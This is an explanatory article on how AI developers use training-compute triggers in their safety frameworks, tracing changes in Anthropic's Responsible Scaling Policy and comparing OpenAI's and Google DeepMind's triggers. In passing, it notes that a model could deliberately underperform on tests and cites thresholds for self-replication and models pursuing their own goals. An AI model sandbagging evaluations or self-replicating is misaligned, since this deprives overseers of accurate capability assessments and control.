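# Training-compute thresholds in AI safety frameworks when AI speeds up model development

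## What a compute trigger is and when it works

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Since 2023, AI companies and lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need new safety tests, reports or safeguards. A compute trigger is a rule that requires these measures once training compute passes a set amount or grows by a set factor. Companies include compute triggers in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that commit them to test models for dangerous abilities and strengthen protections if they find any. Lawmakers use the triggers to separate a few very large models from the many small ones.

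Compute triggers are based on the observation that, for more than a decade, models trained with more computation were usually more capable. This pattern holds less well when developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and AI systems now do part of the research that makes this possible.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a short formula gives the approximate count:

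C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could reach 10^26 FLOP by increasing both parameters and tokens to about 2.4 times those numbers.

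A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators should use training compute, gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take more than half a million chip-weeks. Chips run below their rated speed in real training, so the developer has to estimate a utilisation rate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, follows the European Union's hardware method and puts utilisation at about 85% in one stage of training and 35% in another.

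A model's compute total also depends on which operations are counted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body of AI developers, excludes operations repeated only to save memory and those used on versions of the model that the developer later discards. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Under these conventions, a company could use a lot of compute on experiments to find a better training method, and none of it would count toward the total for the model that benefits.

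### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Modern models train in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this stage as the source of the intelligence that later methods mostly harness. Pretraining loss is the pretrained model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better.

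In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for successful answers or actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. A model that reasons for longer uses more inference compute and often gives better answers, but its training compute stays the same. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that longer reasoning has probably sped up AI progress in general.

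Whether to include RL in the count was a minor question in 2024. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. That reason is weaker now. The research group Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about as much compute as the whole pretraining of GPT-4. If that guess is roughly right, counting pretraining alone can leave out a large share of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of legal thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to inference compute.

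### Why compute became an early signal of capability

Researchers found that pretraining loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same proportion. If α were 0.15, ten times the compute would remove about 29% of that part, and another tenfold increase would remove 29% of what was left.

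This equation condenses a longer one that has separate error terms for model size and training text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the longer form, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which A/N^α shrinks as the model grows and B/D^β shrinks as the training text grows. Its constants differ from those in the short version. If the developer splits each compute budget C optimally between parameters and text, both terms fall as the same power of C, so a single term can replace them.

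The law lets a developer estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it, by training several much smaller models and fitting the curve. The AI company Magic did this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), using 6ND to measure the compute of each run. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Since companies plan large runs in detail, they know the approximate compute months before there is a model to test. A rule based on compute can therefore trigger precautions, such as better security against theft, before training begins.

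Heim and Koessler list further advantages of compute thresholds for regulators. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design. A developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, whereas it may be easy to do badly on a test on purpose. A threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

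Compute, however, is only indirectly related to risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is tight. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. The risk from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that companies and regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify which models to examine. The choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of the model itself.

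### Fixed lines and relative triggers

A fixed trigger applies at a set amount of training compute. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used for its reporting requirements. Everyone can see where the threshold is, and it applies equally to new and established developers. However, the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP depend on the methods available at the time, so the same threshold corresponds to different abilities as methods change.

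A relative trigger applies when a developer's compute reaches a set multiple of an earlier model's, such as four times that of the last model it tested. Several companies chose this form, with factors between two and six. The scaling law supports it, because the same multiple of compute brings the same proportional fall in reducible error wherever the developer starts. With α at 0.15, a fourfold increase removes about 19% of that error. The law doesn't show that 19% is the right amount, so a company that picks a factor of four is judging that a smaller increase is unlikely to make its last tests obsolete.

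A relative trigger measures how far a new model is, in compute, from the last one tested. That measure is of little use if the tests were poor or if testers failed to draw out what the earlier model could do. The trigger also compares a company's models only with its own earlier ones, so it would not catch a newcomer whose first model was already dangerous.

### Raw and effective compute

Raw compute is the number of operations used in training. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency rises when reaching a given level of performance takes less training compute, whether because of better methods or better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributed most of the gain to data in a small-scale comparison of recipes from 2019 to 2025.

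Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out how a company could measure the gain, with invented numbers:

- In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP.
- In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improved methods.
- From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model.
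- The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

In this example, raw compute has tripled and effective compute has grown tenfold. A trigger set at a fourfold increase has been reached if it is based on effective compute, but not if it is based on raw compute.

The efficiency gain in Davidson's example also depends on the amount of training compute, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help more as training compute grows. If the company ran its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, which is a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.3. A company that reports an efficiency gain therefore has to state the scale at which it holds. The gain also depends on how performance is measured. Redwood Research points out that progress can be much larger in some domains than in others, with mathematics and competitive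 programming far ahead in 2025, so a gain measured on mathematics problems would be higher than one measured by loss.

A developer knows its raw compute, and a regulator can check the figure against the developer's records or with its cloud provider. Effective compute follows capability more closely, but measuring it requires the scaling curves of older methods, which only the developer has and which reveal commercially valuable secrets. There is also no agreed performance measure to tie it to. Heim and Koessler therefore considered effective compute suitable for a company's internal use but advised regulators against it.

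Outsiders often do not know the raw figure either, because the largest companies generally keep it confidential. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

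### How often a relative trigger fires

The interval between crossings of a relative trigger follows from two numbers. Let k be the trigger factor and g the factor by which compute grows each year. After t years, compute is g^t times what it was at the last test. The trigger fires when g^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t ln g = ln k, and so

t = ln k / ln g

For effective compute, g is the yearly growth in raw compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. If each grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold trigger then fires after ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A fourfold trigger on raw compute alone fires after ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. The table gives the interval for other rates of growth.

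| Yearly growth in raw compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Fourfold trigger on raw compute | Fourfold trigger on effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15 months | 7.6 months |
| 3.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 13 months | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 30-fold | 15 months | 3.7 months |
| none | 10-fold | never | 7.2 months |

The second row uses Redwood Research's best guesses from May 2025. The last row shows the extreme case, in which a company improves its methods tenfold a year without enlarging its training runs and so would never set off a trigger based on raw compute. The formula assumes steady growth, but in practice compute jumps from one model to the next, so the trigger fires at the first model above the threshold.

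A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a level of capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the same tenfold drop would take under seven months. *The Closing Window* concludes that a legal threshold must come down as efficiency rises if it is to keep covering dangerous models.

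### Three conditions for a valid trigger

A trigger is useful if crossing it usually coincides with a change in capability large enough that earlier safety tests no longer describe what the model can do. This depends on three conditions.

A compute trigger works better when it has **few false negatives**, which are meaningful changes that happen without a crossing. McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, used alone, produces false negatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways they can arise: more inference compute, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one) and fine-tuning (a short round of further training that typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining).

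A compute trigger works better when it has **few false positives**, which are crossings that bring no meaningful change. Redwood Research judged in 2025 that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which had the largest pretraining runs it knew of, did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with far less compute. The example is not clear-cut, because Redwood also thought that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects and had probably received poor reinforcement learning. How much a false positive matters depends on what the crossing triggers. An unnecessary round of tests wastes money, but a rule that halted development based on compute alone would need much better evidence.

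**A compute trigger needs to give warning early enough to act on.** Testers need time to examine a model, and a company needs time to put safeguards in place. Raw compute suits this purpose because the developer can estimate it before training. Effective compute is harder to know in advance because the developer has to measure the new model to know the full gain, although forecasts from smaller runs can help. If a round of tests takes four months and the trigger fires every three, the company will always be behind on testing.

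These conditions conflict, because a lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler noted that efficiency gains make the choice harder, since they are a reason both to lower the threshold, so that it still covers a given capability, and to raise it, as more small developers become able to cross it.

AI-assisted research could make all three conditions harder to meet. If AI systems find better training methods, capability can rise while the size of training runs hardly changes, which produces false negatives on raw compute. McCandlish expects this kind of progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally and quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observed that a very large part of the acceleration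 appears to come from compute efficiency. Moving to effective compute would catch more of these gains, but it could add false positives if AI systems find many improvements that help only on narrow tasks and the company counts them as general. Warning time also shrinks, because g is no longer steady enough to estimate from past years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A testing schedule based on the earlier rate would have been out of date within months.

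## Anthropic's fourfold trigger and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. From September 2023 to February 2026, it required new safety tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Anthropic then rewrote the policy without that rule.

### The sixfold buffer in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a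 model came close to that level before the safeguards were ready.

To find out how close a model was, Anthropic committed to test it after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if that came in the middle of a training run. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools a model can use. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning methods, so better algorithms counted toward the trigger. It planned to measure effective compute by tracking how capabilities scale, for example through the loss on a set of test text.

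Testing takes time and developers train models in separate sizes, so a company that tests only at intervals could train past a dangerous level of capability before noticing. Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests give a warning at a lower level, with a gap between the two equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It called this gap a safety buffer and chose its size together with the factor of four.

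Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning from 10 units upward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 9.9 units and finds nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 39.6 units, and gives a warning. The model's effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches the dangerous level.

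In the worst case, the room left is the buffer divided by the testing interval, here 6/4 = 1.5. If the two were equal, the warning could come just as the model became dangerous. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger so that training could continue safely during testing.

The remaining room, a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, runs out sooner when progress is faster. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic assumed in the next version of its policy, it would last about six weeks. Within a single training run, where compute builds up steadily, it lasts about half as long as the run has already taken, so a run that took two months to reach the test would use it up in one more month.

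Version 1.0 also set out what would happen after a warning. If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and study the model:

- If the tests turned out to be too cautious, with a buffer larger than sixfold, Anthropic would write new ones.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stop until the safeguards were in place.
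- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them.

Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might call for more frequent tests, perhaps at every twofold increase, or for a larger buffer.

### Why the buffer failed in practice

Because the buffer is measured in compute and biology tests produce scores, testers have to know how scores rise with effective compute to set a warning score that corresponds to one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. They also have to know what a dangerous model would score, without having one to test.

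In the October 15, 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and listed several places where it had not followed the policy to the letter. In one domain, its staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company admitted that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

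In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out what a model can do, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step.

### Version 2.0 keeps the four and drops the six

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on the day of that review. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure and asked instead for informal estimates of how further training and research would affect test results. It explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, which it had originally justified as smaller than the buffer, but without a known buffer size, nobody could calculate how much margin a fourfold increase left.

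Anthropic also split testing into two stages. It would first do a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if its effective compute, measured by performance on automated tests in risky domains, was at least four times as high, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of carrying out the policy, could order comprehensive tests in other cases, but otherwise the model needed no more testing. Once a model qualified, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide on safeguards within about a month.

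Version 2.0 also changed the definition of effective compute. The version 1.0 definition had covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but the new one was based on the pretrained model's performance. Effective compute had risen by a factor of K if the new model's improvement on relevant tasks matched what training the old model with K times the compute would achieve. Anthropic planned to track this figure during pretraining, measuring it on a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science. The company called the method an open research question and said it might switch to a different metric.

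Anthropic had no metric for the effect of improvements made after pretraining, so it now accounted for them only by limiting the time between comprehensive tests. Reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable without changing the fourfold measure, and the next test might then be up to six months away.

Anthropic said the three-month interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary posted online when the new version came out, objected that the new rule was weaker. Its main complaint was that Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" without stating how often. If that meant every two months, the company might check a model after 5.5 months, find that no comprehensive test was due, and not check again until 7.5 months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing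 team, who had worked on the update, replied that the policy did require a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the change was reasonable because the old rule seemed to require each round of tests to be finished within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted a six-month interval as adequate for 2024. It argued that the interval would become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, and that Anthropic should then test the final model before releasing it.

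Anthropic's own growth estimates, from a footnote to version 2.0, give some support to the objection. Anthropic estimated that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, so effective compute in the new, narrower sense grew about 12-fold. At that rate a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. Anthropic also estimated, informally, that methods applied after pretraining added another threefold a year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. A model could therefore gain nearly fourfold from pretraining and 1.7-fold from later methods before comprehensive tests were compulsory, a total of almost sevenfold, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. With a three-month limit, the same calculation gives about 5.3-fold.

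### The thousandfold threshold for AI research

Under the fourfold rule, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test. In version 2.0, it also used effective compute to define a new capability threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D). It added this threshold because a model that sped up AI research could bring new abilities faster than the company could evaluate them.

A model would reach the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic counted acceleration as dramatic if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, or if Anthropic projected such growth.

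The calculation multiplies three yearly factors:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The first factor is growth in the compute used to train leading models, and the second is the gain in algorithmic efficiency for language models. Anthropic took both from published estimates. The third, for improvements after pretraining, was its own informal guess. Growth of 35-fold a year compounds to 35² = 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The rounding lowers the threshold slightly, to about 1.94 times the baseline pace.

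*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raised several concerns about this threshold. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy benchmarks. By the time someone has observed thousandfold growth over a year, the current pace will be even higher. Anthropic's definition partly addressed this delay, because a projection was enough. The commentary also suggested that threefold might be too high for post-training improvements, and that progress might slow down even without any effect from AI. If the baseline is too high, AI has to more than double the pace of research to reach the threshold.

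Another of its points was that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling progress in methods, as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. Let c be the yearly growth in compute and a the yearly gain from everything else. Normal progress multiplies effective compute by ca each year, and doubled progress multiplies it by (ca)². If compute still contributes only c, the rest has to supply (ca)²/c, which equals ca². Measured in normal years of improvement in methods, that is

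ln(ca²) / ln a = 2 + ln c / ln a

With c = 4.2 and a = 2.8 × 3 = 8.4, the result is about 2.7. Better methods would have to multiply effective compute by almost 300 in a year, compared with 8.4 at the baseline. AI could therefore double the speed at which researchers improve their methods and still fall well short of the threshold.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective March 31, 2025, split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the automation of an entry-level researcher's work. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration of AI development and required at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states. Anthropic considered a model to be below both thresholds if it could not yet do a wide range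 of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective May 14, 2025, kept the fourfold rule, the six-month limit and the thousandfold figure. It also set a stopping rule based on effective compute. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute.

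By early 2026 AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, had become hard to apply. In its log entry for February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger was defined relative to an existing model, with no compute figure, and two weeks later the whole policy took a similar form.

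### Reports and judgement in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no fourfold rule and no schedule of tests during training. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the capabilities of its publicly released models, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significant further risks. Any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

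Some events require an extra analysis between Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to publish one when it released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. It also had 30 days to publish one after determining that an internal model belonged in the next report. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic compares a newly released model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, including in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Each public analysis therefore resets the baseline for comparison, as each round of tests did under the fourfold rule.

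Anthropic does not define "significantly more capable" with a number. The phrase can cover improvements from any source, including reinforcement learning and better use of tools, so it avoids a gap in version 2.0. However, outsiders cannot calculate when an extra analysis is due. They could not see Anthropic's effective compute under the old rule either, but the company's staff, or an auditor with access to its records, could compare a measured figure with a fixed multiple, whereas now they would have to dispute a judgement.

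The timing has changed as well. Version 1.0 required tests during training, while Anthropic could still stop the run. Now the extra analysis of a public model is due at release, and the analysis of an internal model comes after Anthropic has started using it. Anthropic can still test earlier, but the policy no longer requires tests at a set point in training.

Another weakness of a reporting schedule is that its six-month limit doesn't shorten when progress speeds up, whereas a fourfold trigger is reached sooner. In six months, effective compute grows threefold if its yearly growth is 9-fold, and about sixfold if its yearly growth is 35-fold. Only Anthropic's judgement that a model is significantly more capable can bring an analysis forward. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months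 old just before the next report appears.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained the change by saying that the capability thresholds its tests were meant to check had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It did not discuss the fourfold rule or effective compute. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

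Even a perfect compute trigger would not have solved these problems, because a test that starts at the right moment is still of limited use if its result is unclear or arrives after the next model. Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy because governments had been slow to act on AI safety and because a single company could not easily meet the safeguards planned for higher levels. It gave the example of the strictest security standard proposed by the research organisation RAND, which RAND itself described as not currently possible.

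The rewrite also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that through version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's views rather than Anthropic's, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people and points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

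### From 35-fold to 9-fold

Anthropic kept the threshold for AI research in the rewrite but changed its wording three times in five months. In version 3.0, it dropped the 35-fold and thousandfold figures and asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and a Risk Report covering it needs outside review if Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Anthropic also promised that if it had such a model, or would soon have one, and clearly led its competitors, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

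Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective April 2, 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research. Progress would have to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and automation would have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

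A footnote, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, explains what doubling means. If compute grows threefold and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubled progress means achieving two normal years of growth in one year, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling 9 would give only 18-fold growth, or about 1.3 years of normal progress.

The table compares this example with the baseline in versions 2.0 to 2.2.

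| Yearly growth | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold | 3-fold |
| Improvements after pretraining | 3-fold | no separate figure |
| Baseline, all factors combined | about 35-fold | 9-fold |
| Doubled progress | 1,225-fold, rounded to about 1,000 | 81-fold |
| Status of the figures | rough estimate for 2018–2024 | hypothetical example |

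Most of the apparent drop in Anthropic's threshold, from about 1,000-fold to 81-fold, occurs because the new example leaves out the factor for improvements after pretraining. If it included the same threefold gain, its baseline would be 27-fold and doubled progress would be 729-fold. The rest of the drop comes mainly from the lower figure for compute growth.

In versions 2.0 to 2.2, thousandfold growth was Anthropic's estimate of what would count as dramatic acceleration. In version 3.1, the threshold refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", and the 81-fold figure only illustrates how doubling works. If Anthropic measured a different baseline, it could find that progress had doubled at some other figure. Anyone who treated 81-fold as the threshold while still counting post-training gains would set it too low, since 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 times as fast as the old 35-fold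 baseline.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic explained the new wording in its log. After version 3.0 came out, readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the pace of capability improvement. It wrote in the footnote in version 3.1 that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

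The 9-fold example shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's productivity, and algorithmic efficiency improves twice as fast as a result. Efficiency then rises 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Compute still grows 3-fold, because more productive researchers do not give the company more chips. Effective compute therefore grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is 1.5 years of normal progress. To reach 81-fold growth with the same growth in compute, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, or three times as fast as normal. This matches the formula above, since 2 + ln 3 / ln 3 = 3.

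Even 1.5 may be too high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling the number of ideas does not double progress if experiments have to wait for chips. A company could therefore truthfully report that its researchers had become twice as productive and still be far from the threshold, although it would already have crossed it under the other reading of version 3.0.

Version 3.4 settles another ambiguity. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, perhaps because companies could no longer enlarge their training runs so quickly. With AI tools, it stays at ninefold a year, which would have taken two years at the slower rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. The comparison in version 3.1 counts this as doubled progress.

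In version 3.4, Anthropic added the requirement that progress be twice as fast as the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. It also tightened a related condition. Version 3.1 required only that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration, but version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace may stay constant.

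This makes a false alarm less likely, but AI could also become responsible for most AI progress without crossing this part of the threshold. The test of whether models can replace Anthropic's research staff would still apply. Anthropic acknowledged in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists no version later than 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026).

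## OpenAI's twofold and Google DeepMind's sixfold triggers

Soon after Anthropic set its effective-compute trigger at a factor of four, OpenAI chose a factor of two in December 2023 and Google DeepMind chose six in May 2024. When sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks, only these three had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares the three policies.

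### OpenAI's doubling clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was high or lower.

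These grades are only useful while they are current, so OpenAI promised to test its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. It gave a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" as an example of when to test. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a firmer promise to evaluate all its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

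OpenAI did not define effective compute or a major breakthrough. Effective compute already includes gains from better algorithms, so the breakthrough trigger would matter mainly for advances that this measure misses. OpenAI described one such advance in a hypothetical scenario, where its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, update their forecasts, and conclude that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The prompting method adds nothing to training compute, but it changes how capable the company should expect its models to be.

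OpenAI's definition of critical autonomy also used a factor of two. A model could reach that level by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. If OpenAI used one such improvement in its next training run, it would double its effective compute without buying more chips, which would bring it to the threshold for another round of tests.

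### Google DeepMind's sixfold aim

In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a goal, whereas Anthropic had committed to its fourfold rule. The tests were meant to give early warning of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the company's term for capability thresholds. The commentary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* counts seven CCLs. One describes a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

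Google DeepMind defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, compute and algorithmic progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives a similar figure if a developer increases raw compute (C) sixfold and divides the increase evenly between parameters (N) and training text (D), because each then grows by √6, or about 2.4. If part of the increase in effective compute comes from better algorithms, the model grows less.

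The three-month interval probably mattered more than the factor of six. If "three months of fine-tuning progress" means three calendar months of work, the sixfold rule would trigger first only if effective compute grew more than sixfold in three months, equivalent to 1,296-fold (6^4) growth a year. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated later in 2024, a sixfold increase takes six months. The sixfold rule would then matter mainly for a large jump between models, or for a model that nobody was fine-tuning.

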